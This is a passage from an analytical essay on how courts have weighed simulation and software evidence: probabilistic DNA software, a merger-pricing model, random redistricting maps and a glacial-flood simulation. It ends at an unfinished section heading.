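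Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). A federal judge in Pennsylvania had also ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code, as The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reported. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, had told that judge to expect six flaws per 1,000 lines of code, which would come to about 1,000 flaws in TrueAllele. Defense experts examined the code in that case, *United States v. Ellis*, but the defendant pleaded guilty, so their findings were never tested at trial.

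### Gissantaner and the eight or nine cells

Daniel Gissantaner's felony record barred him from having a gun. During an argument in Michigan, a neighbor told a 911 dispatcher that he had one, and police found a pistol in a chest belonging to his roommate. An analyst concluded that the skin cells on the pistol came from three people. The DNA software STRmix attributed 68 percent of the DNA to one person, 25 percent to another and 7 percent to the third, whose profile matched Gissantaner's. That 7 percent was about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram), the amount in eight or nine cells. STRmix calculated a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1.

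The district judge appointed two experts. Both considered STRmix reliable in general, but one thought it unreliable for this sample, and the judge excluded the evidence. She wanted testing independent of the developers and noted that the program remained controversial among computer scientists. She also found gaps in the state police laboratory's validation records. The summary did not mention mixtures in which someone had contributed so little DNA, and the supplementary data omitted the likelihood ratios and false-positive rates for such mixtures.

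The Sixth Circuit reversed the district judge. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), Judge Sutton wrote that the Daubert factor on testing concerns whether a method can be tested, and that disputes about how well someone tested it usually belong to the jury. He also wrote that peer review does not require independent authors, because the anonymous reviewers supply some independence. More than fifty peer-reviewed articles had discussed STRmix, at least two of them by people unconnected with its development. Sutton also pointed out that the skeptical court-appointed expert was president of the firm that employed Gissantaner's expert.

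The laboratory had tested the program on smaller contributions than Gissantaner's. In one of its mixtures a person supplied 4 percent of the DNA, and in another a person supplied 26 picograms. In a third, a person supplied 3.2 percent and 32 picograms, both below Gissantaner's figures. The FBI had tested similar samples, and a published compilation from 31 laboratories supported using STRmix on mixtures in which one person contributed little DNA. So the sample fell within the validated range, and the reversal was right on that point. But the missing false-positive rates were a real gap, because they would have shown how well the program performed at the low end of that range. Sutton thought the district judge should have accepted the government's offer of more data before excluding the evidence.

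For the program's error rate, he relied mainly on a study of 300,000 people known not to have contributed to a mixture. STRmix correctly excluded them 99.1 percent of the time, and most of its mistakes involved low ratios. This is good evidence that the program rarely implicates the wrong person. It also partly answers the New Jersey court's point about true values, because scientists who make a mixture in a laboratory know who is in it, but they don't know how large the ratio should be. If the program's ratios are accurate, a non-contributor should receive a ratio of 49 million or more at most once in 49 million tries. A study of 300,000 people is much too small to distinguish that rate from one in a million.

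*Gissantaner* does not contradict *Pickett*, because Gissantaner's lawyers did not complain on appeal about their access to the code. STRmix's owners make the code available to defense experts on request, as a Washington, DC judge noted in a ruling described in PR Newswire's *DC Court Rules STRmix Source Code Inspection Is Available, But Unnecessary* (2019). This makes it harder for Cybergenetics to argue that disclosure would hurt its business, because STRmix leads the market, according to evidence that Sutton quoted. However, STRmix belongs to government agencies, which may worry less about losing business.

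### Wakefield: can a programmer answer for a program?

John Wakefield stood trial in New York for strangling a man with a guitar amplifier cord in 2010. The state police laboratory ignored peaks below a set height, leaving 4 of 15 loci from the back of the victim's collar. It calculated a probability of 1 in 1,088 that an unrelated person had contributed. TrueAllele used all the peaks in the same data and produced a ratio of 170 quintillion. The two statistics are not strictly comparable, but the gap between them shows how much of the evidence's apparent strength came from the program.

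Wakefield's lawyers argued that scientists could not generally accept a program whose code they had never seen, especially when Perlin had helped with most of its roughly 25 validation studies. New York's highest court rejected both points in 2022. DiFiore wrote that the journals had disclosed Perlin's interest, that laboratories had run four studies independently, and that New York's forensic science commission had approved the program. The defense had asked for the code but called no expert at the Frye hearing and never made a motion showing a particular need for it. At trial, its own expert agreed that Wakefield's DNA was on the collar and the cord.

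The Sixth Amendment entitles defendants to confront the witnesses against them, and Wakefield argued that the real witness was the source code, with Perlin merely reciting its results. The court agreed that the right applied to TrueAllele's report, which was testimonial because Cybergenetics had prepared it for the prosecution. Nobody can cross-examine source code, but the court held that Wakefield had been able to confront the people responsible, since both Perlin and the laboratory's analyst testified. An analyst sets how many contributors TrueAllele assumes and how long it runs, and a lawyer can ask about those choices.

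Judge Rivera thought the trial judge should have excluded TrueAllele's results. She voted to uphold the conviction only because the other evidence was overwhelming, including testimony from three people that Wakefield had admitted the killing. She quoted Perlin's own testimony: "The computer does the work, we don't." In her view, publishing the formulas but not the code was like a student naming the right equation and giving an answer without showing the work. A teacher would know the correct answer, but here nobody did. She also doubted the independence of the state police studies, because the laboratory had already spent time and money adopting the program. She suggested that later defendants might get the code under a protective order. The New York Appellate Digest (2022) described whether they could as an open question.

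Cross-examining Perlin was unlikely to expose coding errors, because a programmer can only testify to what he believes the code does, and he would presumably have fixed any mistake he knew about. Perlin was also an unusually well-informed witness. He said the main barrier to adopting this kind of software was teaching laboratory analysts enough about it to testify.

### Testing the outputs or reading the code

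In March 2026, a federal appeals court firmly favored testing over disclosure of the source code. Police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identification, and TrueAllele calculated a ratio of 11.5 trillion linking him to DNA on it. Judge Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, upheld the trial judge's decision to admit the evidence without disclosure of the code. The defense had received the algorithm, a log of changes and bug fixes, and access to a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 other DNA profiles. The government also cited 42 validation studies, including one from 2014 with a false-positive rate of 0.005 percent. Its expert, TrueAllele's developer, estimated the chance of error in this case at about one in 146 trillion. He derived that figure from the strength of the ratio and could not have obtained it by counting mistakes.

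The argument for relying on tests is that any error that matters will change the program's answers, so people can find it by running the program on samples whose contributors they know, without having to understand 170,000 lines of code. Cybergenetics also ran Anderson's data through five unaffiliated programs and got similar likelihood ratios. This agreement is probably the best available reply to the objection that a likelihood ratio has no true value, because separate programming teams are unlikely to have made the same coding mistake. The programs could still share a mistaken assumption about how DNA behaves, and the developer itself ran the comparison.

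One argument for reading the code is that testing cannot cover every sample. Heimdahl and Matthews told the New Jersey court that TrueAllele's behavior is not continuous, so correct results on some samples do not guarantee correct results on slightly different ones. FST, another DNA program, had an undisclosed rule that removed data only when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. A tester who did not know about the rule would have had no reason to try samples on either side of that number. Software can also change after it is tested. Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice, pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used against Pickett was newer than every validation study the state had cited.

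The two courts also disagreed about whose acceptance counts. The New Jersey judges included computer scientists in the relevant field. Bove limited the field to forensic DNA specialists, reasoning that much of science uses software and that he saw no clear limit on who would count if programmers did. That is a fair concern, but geneticists are not the obvious people to judge whether code contains errors. Bove added that Daubert is not a way to obtain evidence and that other rules require prosecutors to share what they have. But those rules mostly cover material held by the prosecution team, and the code belongs to a private company.

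Experience since *Pickett* has somewhat favored the developers. One of the experts who examined TrueAllele's code in *Ellis* later testified for Anderson and identified no specific fault in it. This is only modest evidence that the code is sound, because he had wanted more access than he got. Anderson's lawyers also never asked for relief from the *Ellis* protective order so that he could discuss his findings. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty rulings admitting TrueAllele over a challenge, nine of them upheld on appeal. The *Pickett* court ruled on disclosure and left reliability undecided, so its decision is not an exception.

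New Jersey has since replaced *Frye* in criminal cases with a test closer to *Daubert*. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, a quadruple murder case, Judge Lemieux (2025) admitted STRmix results after twelve days of testimony and argument. The defense's computer scientists called a comprehensive review of the software essential, but none of them had completed one for the hearing. Prosecutors had argued that the volume of testing on known samples was enough to show that the software was reliable, and that Heimdahl had mischaracterized the results of earlier code reviews, both in this case and in *Pickett*.

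The record supports admitting well-tested software before outsiders have read its code, if the defense can run the same version on samples it chooses. It does not justify refusing outright to show the code, because disclosure under a protective order does the developer little harm and may reveal a rule like FST's. AI developers can expect similar arguments over model weights and test logs.

Independent data are also still scarce. In *United States v. Russell*, an unpublished 2024 decision, the Ninth Circuit held that a trial judge had wrongly admitted STRmix evidence without a Daubert hearing. The court cited a draft report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. The agency's final report, published that December, dropped one criticism from the draft but still found too little public data for an outside assessment of these programs. Bove replied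 that federal law had never made external review decisive.

A defendant can also get DNA evidence excluded without seeing the source code, by showing that the laboratory went beyond what it can reliably do. In 2025 a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. Relatives share many alleles, which makes their DNA hard to separate. The judge cited gaps in the laboratory's capability and the government's failure to give the laboratory necessary facts, according to *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a page from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The government appealed.

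## AT&T and Alexander: simulations that left out part of the facts

In disputes over mergers and electoral maps, both sides usually know how the simulation works and argue about what it omits, whereas lawyers in the DNA cases wanted to see inside the software. Merger and map simulations deal with human choices, such as what price two companies will agree on or where legislators will draw a boundary, and people respond to many things that a modeler may leave out. In *United States v. AT&T* (2018) and *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), the simulations were admissible, but judges ultimately gave them little or no weight.

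### From a blackout threat to a price rise

In October 2016 AT&T, which owned the satellite television service DirecTV, announced that it would buy Time Warner in a $108 billion deal. Time Warner owned Turner Broadcasting, whose channels included CNN, TNT and TBS. Turner licensed those channels to DirecTV and its rivals. The Justice Department sued to block the merger under the Clayton Act, which prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

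When two competitors merge, the government can point to their combined market share. AT&T and Turner were supplier and customer, so no market share would change right away, and the government had to prove the harm in another way. It called the economist Carl Shapiro, who had built a merger simulation, a model that calculates how prices would change if two companies had the same owner. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. AT&T, Inc* (2019), the appeals court's decision in the case, sets out his reasoning:

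1. Turner and a cable company negotiate a fee. If they fail to agree, the channels go dark. This "blackout" costs Turner its fees and advertising revenue, and it costs the cable company the subscribers who leave.
2. The side with less to lose from a blackout gets a better price. This is the Nash bargaining theory, named after the mathematician John Nash.
3. After the merger, some of the subscribers who leave the cable company would switch to DirecTV, and Turner's new owner would profit from them. A blackout would therefore hurt Turner's side less than before.
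4. Turner could then demand a higher fee. No blackout has to happen, because the threat is enough.
5. The cable company would pass some of the increase on to its subscribers.

In the simplest version of the theory, the two sides split the gains from a deal equally. Every dollar that AT&T could earn from a blackout is a dollar less that it gains by making a deal, and the fee has to rise by 50 cents to make the split equal again. So

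increase in fee = ½ × N × L × D × M

where N is the cable company's number of subscribers, L is the share who would leave in a blackout, D is the share of those leavers who would choose AT&T, and M is AT&T's profit on each. Suppose a cable company has 1 million subscribers, 10 percent would leave, 30 percent of the leavers would go to AT&T, and AT&T would earn $40 a month from each. A blackout would bring AT&T 30,000 customers and $1.2 million a month. The fee would rise by $600,000 a month, or 60 cents per subscriber.

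Shapiro's model predicted that rival distributors would pay Turner $587 million more a year. It also predicted that AT&T would save $352 million a year, because Turner would no longer add a profit margin when it sold channels to its own parent company. He then estimated how much of these costs and savings the companies would pass on to consumers, and calculated that consumers would pay a net $286 million more a year at 2016 levels, with larger increases later.

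### The disputed inputs

AT&T's experts attacked the model's inputs. Shapiro had taken his subscriber-loss rate from a consultant's report for the cable company Charter, and he conceded that he had not known the figure was later changed. The experts also argued that he had no reliable method for estimating how many of those subscribers would switch to AT&T. The trial judge, Richard Leon, agreed with much of this. According to *Professor Salop and U.S. v. AT&T* (Ordover, Sidak and Willig, 2018), Leon also found that Shapiro had used outdated and inflated profit margins for AT&T, and that modest changes to the inputs turned the predicted price rise into a fall.

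The formula shows how that could happen. If only 5 percent of subscribers would leave in a blackout, the fee increase in the example drops from 60 cents to 30, while AT&T's savings stay the same. The model's net result was the difference between a large cost and a large saving, so a moderate error in the cost could reverse it. This sensitivity was a more serious weakness than any one bad input, because the government had to show that prices would probably rise, and the model could not show that without well-measured inputs.

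### The contracts and the arbitration offer

Better inputs would not have fixed all of the model's problems, because it also omitted two facts about the industry. One was that Turner already had long-term contracts with distributors, which would significantly limit its ability to raise fees until 2021. Because the model omitted these contracts, it predicted harm too early.

The second omitted fact was an irrevocable offer, open for seven years, that Turner sent to about 1,000 distributors a week after the government sued. If a distributor and Turner could not agree on a fee, the distributor could take the dispute to an arbitrator, who would choose between the two sides' final offers. The channels would stay on the air in the meantime. All of the model's predictions were based on the threat of a blackout, which the offer ruled out. Shapiro acknowledged that he would need "a completely different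 model" to account for the offer.

Shapiro testified that he did not model arbitration because the bargaining model was well established and he knew of no comparable model for arbitration, according to Thompson's (2019) antitrust conference presentation. The presentation also includes an argument that the merger would raise fees anyway, because AT&T would want Turner to submit higher final offers to the arbitrators. That is plausible, since AT&T would still benefit from its rivals' higher costs. But Shapiro's model did not estimate the size of this effect, and an arbitrator can reject an offer that is too high.

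### What had happened after earlier mergers

AT&T's main evidence against the model was a statistical analysis of real prices by the economist Dennis Carlton. The analysis covered Comcast's 2011 merger with NBC Universal and two earlier break-ups, of News Corp. and DirecTV in 2008 and of Time Warner and Time Warner Cable in 2009. Carlton found that common ownership of channels and distributors had no statistically significant effect on channel prices, and many of his results showed lower prices. The government offered no comparable analysis. Executives also testified that they had ignored the interests of affiliated distributors when they negotiated. NBC Universal's lead negotiator said he had "never once" taken Comcast's cable business into account.

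Failing to find a significant effect does not prove that the effect is zero, especially with only three examples, and Shapiro objected that the earlier deals were of different types. Comcast had also agreed to the same kind of arbitration as a condition of its merger, so the lack of a price rise there is weak evidence of what an unrestricted company would do. It is a fair guide, though, to what AT&T would do while Turner's offer lasted.

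The companies' own earlier filings also supported the government's case. In 2010, before AT&T owned it, DirecTV told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that "a standard economic model" predicted higher prices from the Comcast merger. In its appeal, the Justice Department (2018) argued that both AT&T and the FCC had previously accepted bargaining theory as a good fit for pay television. Leon gave the old filings little weight because the companies had written them as competitors of Comcast and services such as Netflix had since changed the market.

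The D.C. Circuit was uneasy about part of Leon's reasoning. He had emphasized that Turner would never carry out a long blackout, but Nash's theory is about how the threat of one affects the price. Time Warner's chief executive had compared the change to having a 950-pound weight fall on Turner instead of a 1,000-pound one. In Nash's theory, that 50-pound difference affects the price even if nobody would ever choose to drop either weight, so the government had the stronger argument on this point. The court affirmed anyway, because it could overturn Leon's factual findings only if they were clearly wrong, and it considered the dispute about economic theory largely irrelevant for the seven years of the arbitration offer.

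### How a computer draws 20,000 maps

Simulated electoral maps model where a legislature would have put district boundaries if it had followed only certain rules. American states redraw their districts after each census, and a legislature can gerrymander them by drawing the lines to help a party or weaken a racial group's voting power. An odd result doesn't prove gerrymandering. Democrats tend to cluster in cities, for example, so even a neutral map may waste many of their votes.

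To account for geography, an analyst starts with a state's precincts, including their populations and past votes. The analyst then sets rules for the program, typically that each district must have nearly the same population, form a single connected piece, be reasonably compact and split few counties. The program groups the precincts into districts at random within those rules. Some programs build each district outward from a starting precinct. Others repeatedly redraw parts of a complete map, using the same family of sampling methods as the DNA software. Once the program has produced thousands of maps, the analyst applies the past votes to each one, counts how many seats each party would have won, and sees where the enacted map falls in the range.

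Every simulated map uses the same voters living in the same places, so geography cannot explain why the enacted map is unusual. The difference must come from chance or from something that influenced the legislature but was left out of the program's rules. With thousands of maps, the analyst can often rule out chance. It is harder to show which omitted influence was responsible.

*League of Women Voters v. Pennsylvania* (2018) is the best-known case in which this kind of evidence succeeded. Under a map from 2011, Republicans had won 13 of the state's 18 seats in Congress in three straight elections, including one in which they received slightly less than half the vote. The political scientist Jowei Chen simulated 500 maps using only traditional redistricting rules, and none gave Republicans more than 10 seats. The enacted map also split 28 counties, while his maps split 11 to 16.

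Legislators often want to protect incumbents, and Chen's rules had left this out. He simulated another 500 maps that avoided putting incumbents in the same district, and again none produced 13 Republican seats. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court called his testimony perhaps the most compelling evidence in the case and struck down the legislature's map under the state constitution. The evidence was so strong because Chen used the second set of maps to test the most obvious innocent explanation instead of arguing that it was unlikely.

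Chen left partisanship out of his rules because it was the influence he wanted to detect. Federal courts stopped hearing partisan gerrymandering claims after *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019). An expert in that case had drawn 3,000 maps of North Carolina, and every one would have elected at least one more Democrat than the real map. The US Supreme Court held that the Constitution gives federal judges no standard for deciding how much partisan advantage is too much. It did not rule that the simulations were wrong.

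### Milligan: a state relies on the simulations

Challenges based on race can still go to federal court. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act prohibits voting rules that leave members of a racial group with less opportunity than others to elect the candidates they prefer. In the Supreme Court case *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), Black voters challenged an Alabama map that gave them a majority in only one of seven districts, although about 27 percent of the state's residents were Black. The challengers offered maps with two majority-Black districts.

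Alabama wanted to use simulations to defend its map. Willamette Law Online's *Allen v. Milligan* (2023) explained that the state proposed a "race-neutral benchmark": the average or median number of majority-minority districts in millions of computer-generated maps that took no account of race. If the state's map had as many, the challenge would fail. The proposal answered a real question, which Justice Thomas quoted from an earlier judge in his Supreme Court dissent: "Diluted relative to what benchmark?"

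The majority found the proposal "compelling neither in theory nor in practice," as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Allen v. Milligan*. It objected that Section 2 requires judges to consider all the circumstances and a map's effects, whereas the benchmark would make one comparison decisive. The Court also doubted that the existing simulations resembled real mapmaking. One set of 2 million maps used population figures from the 2010 census instead of the 2020 census and ignored rules about keeping communities and towns together. Even with better data, analysts would have to choose among dozens of ways to measure compactness, and their choice could change the average.

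The Court also noted that Alabama has at least trillions of trillions of possible maps, far more than the 2 million simulated. This point was weaker, because a properly drawn sample can represent a much larger whole, as when a poll of 1,000 people describes a country of 300 million. The choice of rules was the more serious problem, because drawing more maps under the wrong rules does not make them more realistic.

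### Alexander: race or politics?

A year later the Court considered a case in which the simulations left out politics. South Carolina's Republican legislature wanted to make the coastal First Congressional District safer for its party, and the new map raised the projected Republican vote there by 1.36 percentage points, to 54.39 percent. The state moved 53,000 people into the district and about 140,000 out, including more than 60 percent of the district's Black residents in Charleston County. Three trial judges concluded that the mapmakers had aimed to keep Black residents at about 17 percent of the district's voting-age population.

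Sorting voters into districts mainly by race is usually unconstitutional, but federal courts will not stop states from sorting them by party. At least 90 percent of Black voters in South Carolina supported the Democratic candidate for president in 2020, so sorting by race and sorting by party can produce nearly the same map. In *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), the Supreme Court required the challengers to show that race, not politics, explained the boundary.

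The challengers' expert, Kosuke Imai, had simulated 20,000 maps without using data on race or party. On average, the district had a larger share of Black voters in his maps than in the real one. But the state's expert showed that 91 percent of the simulated districts would have voted Democratic in 2020. A legislature that wanted a Republican seat would have rejected those districts for that reason alone, and any version it preferred would probably have had fewer Black voters. Imai's result was therefore to be expected whether the mapmakers had used race or only party.

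Justice Alito, writing for the majority, found that Imai's simulations also failed to account for how much of the old district's core a new map preserves. Legislators usually start from the old map, and the enacted plan kept 83 percent of the district's core, while Imai's maps kept 69 percent on average. Alito pointed out that Imai could have controlled for both partisanship and core retention by selecting only maps that were at least as Republican as the old district and preserved at least 83 percent of its core.

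Justice Kagan wrote in her dissent that Imai's simulation study was irrelevant to the dispute over politics because he had designed it to answer a different defense, which was that traditional rules such as compactness explained the boundary. She relied instead on the challengers' other studies, which did control for party. One, by Jordan Ragusa, found that the mapmakers had removed 41 percent of precincts with more than 1,000 Biden voters but 62 percent of those with more than 1,000 Black voters. Another, by Baodong Liu, found that they had moved 26 percent of the district's Black Democrats out of it, compared with 19 percent of its white Democrats. The state had criticized these studies but produced none of its own.

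The majority answered that Ragusa and Liu had also failed to control for whether a precinct was close enough to the boundary for the state to move it. Kagan replied that the old district was a narrow strip along the coast, so nearly everyone in it lived near the boundary. Her answer seems adequate for most of the district, though Alito insisted that many precincts would have had to jump over others.

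His objection to how Ragusa measured politics is harder to dismiss. Ragusa counted Biden's votes in each precinct without subtracting Trump's. A precinct with 500 votes for Biden and 600 for Trump would therefore look more Democratic than one with 400 for Biden and 250 for Trump, although a Republican mapmaker would want to keep the first and remove the second. Some precincts with more than 1,000 Biden voters may have leaned Republican, but precincts with more than 1,000 Black voters were much less likely to. The gap between 41 and 62 percent may thus partly reflect politics.

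### The missing alternative map

Besides rejecting the studies, the majority told trial judges to count it against challengers who don't offer an alternative map that meets the legislature's political goal with a better racial balance. Alito reasoned that any expert with a computer can make such maps, so if a well-funded challenger doesn't offer one, it probably doesn't exist.

Imai's simulations used a large random sample to show what kind of map is typical under certain rules, but this test requires only an alternative map showing that a particular combination is possible. A program can search for such a map directly. In a Supreme Court brief in a later case, the Tulane University professors Mislove, Fauci and Mattei (2025) described computational redistricting in this sense, as using algorithms to help draw maps meant to satisfy several goals at once.

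However, the inference from a missing map can be wrong. Suppose a mapmaker moves Black voters out of a district because race is the best available predictor of how people will vote. The majority agreed that using race as a stand-in for politics can be unconstitutional. But if race and party are closely enough linked, no map could reach the same Republican vote with many more Black residents, whether or not the mapmaker used race. The challengers would then lose because they could not produce an impossible map. In such a case, evidence about the mapmaker's conduct would be more useful than any number of maps. The trial judges had such evidence, including testimony that the mapmaker's screen showed the district's racial makeup as he moved its lines. They did not believe his claim that he had ignored that information.

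### Callais and the state's own algorithm

The Supreme Court extended this approach to the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on April 29, 2026. For forty years, voters who brought a Section 2 claim had begun by showing that the state could draw another reasonable district in which a minority group was the majority. They must now also draw their maps without using race, and those maps must achieve all of the state's legitimate goals as well as the state's own map does. Those goals can include a chosen number of Republican seats or a safe margin for an incumbent.

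The maps that Black voters in Louisiana offered failed this test. They put Representative Julia Letlow, a Republican whom the state wanted to protect, in a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans.

*Callais* also gave simulations a larger role in theory. Alito described the legislature's criteria as the settings of an algorithm, and wrote that minority voters are entitled to whatever opportunity those settings would produce. If the algorithm yields many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state has no legitimate reason for rejecting them all, judges can infer that race was the motive. This resembles the benchmark the Court had turned down three years earlier in *Milligan*. The majority said that *Milligan* had rejected only Alabama's claim that such a benchmark was always necessary, and that Alabama had not defended its map on political grounds.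 Kagan, again in dissent, replied that both tests rest on the mistaken idea that a neutral reason for a map excuses its effects.

Kagan also argued that challengers will rarely be able to meet the new conditions. Suppose a state says it wants Republicans to win all six of its seats, and its Black residents vote overwhelmingly for Democrats. A map with a majority-Black district would then have a Democratic seat, so no program could find one that met the state's goal. The majority was confident in modern computers, but more computing power would not remove this conflict, which follows from simple arithmetic. Simulation may still help where voters of different races support different candidates within the same party, because a partisan goal would not explain the boundary. But Kagan warned that a state could then name another goal, such as protecting a particular incumbent.

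### Who has to account for an omission?

The party that relied on a simulation usually had to address the facts the simulation left out, but courts differed in how much proof they required from the other side. In *AT&T*, the government had the burden of persuasion throughout. Once it had made an initial case, the companies had to produce evidence that its prediction was inaccurate, and they did so with the contracts, the arbitration offer and Carlton's data. They did not have to run their own simulation of prices with those facts included.

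South Carolina had a lighter burden in *Alexander* because the challengers had to rule out politics as the explanation for the map, and the Court presumed that the legislature had acted in good faith. But the state had announced its political aim while it was drawing the map, so the challengers could have tested for it before trial. *Callais* lets a state rely on any "specified" goal that the Constitution allows. Kagan worries that states will invent goals to suit the lawsuit, which would be less of a concern if judges required evidence that the legislature had actually pursued those goals.

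It also matters who can rerun the simulation. Chen could add incumbents to his rules and draw another 500 maps, and Imai could have added party, but Shapiro had no established model of arbitration to use. The majority in *Alexander* justified requiring an alternative map largely on the ground that one is easy to make. That reasoning does not apply to a simulation that only one side can run.

Safety simulations often belong to that category. A software agent may do no damage in 10,000 simulated tasks because no simulated user tried to trick it, just as an aircraft may look safe because a simulation assumed that pilots would react quickly. A regulator could tell a developer seeking its approval to add deceptive users and rerun the tests. In a lawsuit, the injured person would usually bear the burden of proof and could point out the omission, but could not show how much it mattered without access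 to the simulator.

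## Lliuya v. RWE: a court's own experts simulate a flood

German civil courts usually appoint their own experts. When a Peruvian homeowner sued the energy company RWE over flood risk, the judges therefore commissioned the simulation themselves, whereas in most of the American cases one side presented a simulation and the other attacked it. The court's experts estimated about a 1 percent chance that a flood would reach the man's house within 30 years, and the court ruled against him.

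Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, co-owns a house in Huaraz, about 25 kilometers from Laguna Palcacocha, a glacial lake. In 1941 the lake broke through its moraine, a natural wall of glacial rubble, and the flood killed several thousand people. Lliuya argued that global warming had enlarged the lake and weakened the slopes above it. He wanted RWE to pay 0.38 percent of the cost of protecting his house, matching what he said was the company's share of global greenhouse gas emissions. A court in Essen dismissed the case in 2016, reasoning that the danger would exist even without RWE's emissions. Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), the higher regional court that heard his appeal, disagreed with that reasoning and took evidence on whether a flood threatened the house.

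### The experts and the site visit

The judges first invited the parties to agree on suitable experts by a deadline in March 2018, according to Oberlandesgericht Hamm's press release *Gegenvorstellung* (2018). Rolf Katzenbach, a geotechnical engineer from Darmstadt, and Johannes Hübl, a natural hazards specialist from Vienna, eventually did the work.

In May 2022 the court's experts spent three days at the house and the lake with two of the judges and both parties. They surveyed the area around the lake by drone to build a three-dimensional terrain model. On the fourth day they met local officials, who agreed that the existing drainage pipes could lower the lake by at least four meters. The officials kept the water high because it supplies the city's drinking water. The experts could see that the glacier had retreated, but they found no sign that the slopes had become unstable. They had planned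 to drill into the slopes and measure the temperature inside, but they lacked permits and the drilling cost too much.

### From falling ice to water at the house

The experts followed guidance from an international group of glacier scientists, which divides this kind of flood into six steps:

1. Ice or rock falls into the lake and creates a wave. Peruvian agencies had identified blocks of glacier that might break off, the largest about 1.17 million cubic meters. The experts calculated the falls with two independent programs.
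2. The wave travels across the lake.
3. It runs up against the moraine and two artificial dams, and some of the water spills over.
4. The water may erode the barrier and drain the lake. The experts assumed no erosion at the moraine, because the water would not carry loosened material much farther.
5. The flood runs down the valley, picking up sediment on the steep stretch above the city.
6. It reaches the property at a certain depth and speed.

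The experts then calculated the smallest event that would put water on Lliuya's property and called it scenario X. At least 1.4 million cubic meters of ice would have to fall along the length of the lake, raise a wave at least 20 meters high and send 700,000 cubic meters of water over the barrier. Their first report treated the flood as clear water and predicted a depth of 0.5 to 1 meter at the back of the property. Their second report added erosion and sediment. In its most critical version of scenario X, the water was at most 20 centimeters deep and moved at 1.5 to 1.7 meters per second. The experts said this would not damage the building's structure.

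The simulated depth was sensitive to the inputs. In one run, raising the flood's density from 1,000 to 1,100 kilograms per cubic meter put one to two meters of water at the house. At densities above 1,200, friction stopped the flood before it reached the property. The experts dismissed the deep result because that run released all the water at once, from a point below the moraine. Those assumptions look unrealistic, but the run shows that the 20-centimeter figure depends on choices about how the flood starts and what it carries.

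The experts had validated the avalanche programs against events at the lake in 2003, 2019 and 2021, which is good practice but leaves most of the chain unchecked. The 2003 slide also involved only 83,800 cubic meters, about one-seventeenth of the volume scenario X requires. Several simplifications, however, exaggerated the danger. The experts treated the whole barrier as if it were the height of its lowest dam, although on average it is four meters higher. They also ignored a shallow stretch in front of the dams that would cut the overflow by about a fifth. When they simulated the collapse of three neighboring blocks totaling 2.5 million cubic meters, only 330,000 cubic meters spilled over, less than half the overflow scenario X requires.

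### How five events became 1 percent

To find out how often a 20-meter wave would occur, the experts used the waves from documented events at the lake since 2003, four in the first report and five in the second. They fitted a Gumbel distribution, a curve that hydrologists use to estimate the size of rare extremes, and read off a return interval of about 3,000 years. The chance of at least one such event in n years is

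P = 1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ

where T is the return interval. With T at 3,000 and n at 30, P is 1 percent. The written report had said less than 3 percent, which corresponds to an interval of more than 1,000 years, and the experts gave the lower figure at the hearing in March 2025.

This is the weakest part of the calculation, because two decades of records provide little evidence about events that happen once in 3,000 years. On a Gumbel curve, each doubling of the return interval adds roughly the same amount to the wave's height. The experts expected a wave of 8 to 10 meters every 45 years, which implies a little under two meters per doubling. So if an 18-meter wave were enough to reach the house, the risk would be about 2 percent instead of 1. A curve that allowed for more extreme events would raise the risk further. The court's discussion of the probability gives no margin of error.

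### Warming slopes and missing data

Lliuya's experts objected that the calculation predicted the future from the past even though the climate is warming. Permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year, strengthens wet rock and soil, and the court's experts agreed that slopes lose this support when permafrost thaws. According to Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025), an expert for Lliuya said this "climate factor" raised the probability of a flood wave to 10 or even 20 percent.

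Two reports estimated the chance of a large rockfall, which the court's experts had excluded as a trigger. Wilfried Haeberli of the University of Zurich started with the frequency of large rockfalls in the Alps, adjusted it to the area of vulnerable slopes above the lake, and multiplied by two to four for warming. He estimated about a 30 percent chance that more than a million cubic meters of rock would fall within 30 years. The Canadian firm BGC Engineering started with rockfalls in the surrounding national park, which implied a chance of 0.05 percent. It then multiplied the frequency by 100 to account for local conditions and shrinking permafrost, which raised the chance to 4.7 percent.

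The court rejected both estimates. Its best reason was that they gave the probability of a rockfall, while a flood at the house also requires all the later steps. The court's experts also said that Haeberli had counted Alpine rockfalls unrelated to ice and had doubled the vulnerable area above the lake. With both corrected, his method gave a 5.6 percent probability of a rockfall. The experts found no basis for BGC's factor of 100, and BGC's own satellite measurements had shown no large-scale movement of the slopes. The rock around the lake is also a solid mass that formed deep underground and is not prone to large falls.

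The court's answer on climate change was less convincing. It accepted that the experts had accounted for warming by assuming that ice blocks which are now stable would break off. But that assumption affects the size of the simulated floods, while the 1 percent came from the frequency of past waves, so it does not address the possibility that warming will make large falls more common. The judges' fallback argument, that even quadrupling the risk would leave it below 5 percent, was better.

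Nobody had the long-term measurements needed to show where permafrost existed above the lake or whether it was thawing. Each side offered a map drawn without local temperature data. Because Lliuya had the burden of proof, the lack of data counted against him. A regulator deciding whether to protect the city could reasonably treat the same lack of data as a reason for caution.

Lliuya's side also criticized the use of only five past events. The judges answered that the lake has been roughly its present size only since 2003, and that the 1941 flood came through a thin, unstable moraine that no longer exists. These are good reasons to leave out 1941, but five events is still a small sample. The experts added that counting smaller events, or going back 83 years, would have lowered the probability.

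The simulation also left out two other glacial lakes that Lliuya said endangered his house, so the 1 percent figure covers only one lake. He raised the other two in January 2024, after the first report, and the court ruled that this was too late because the experts would have had to return to Peru.

### Turning a probability into a threshold

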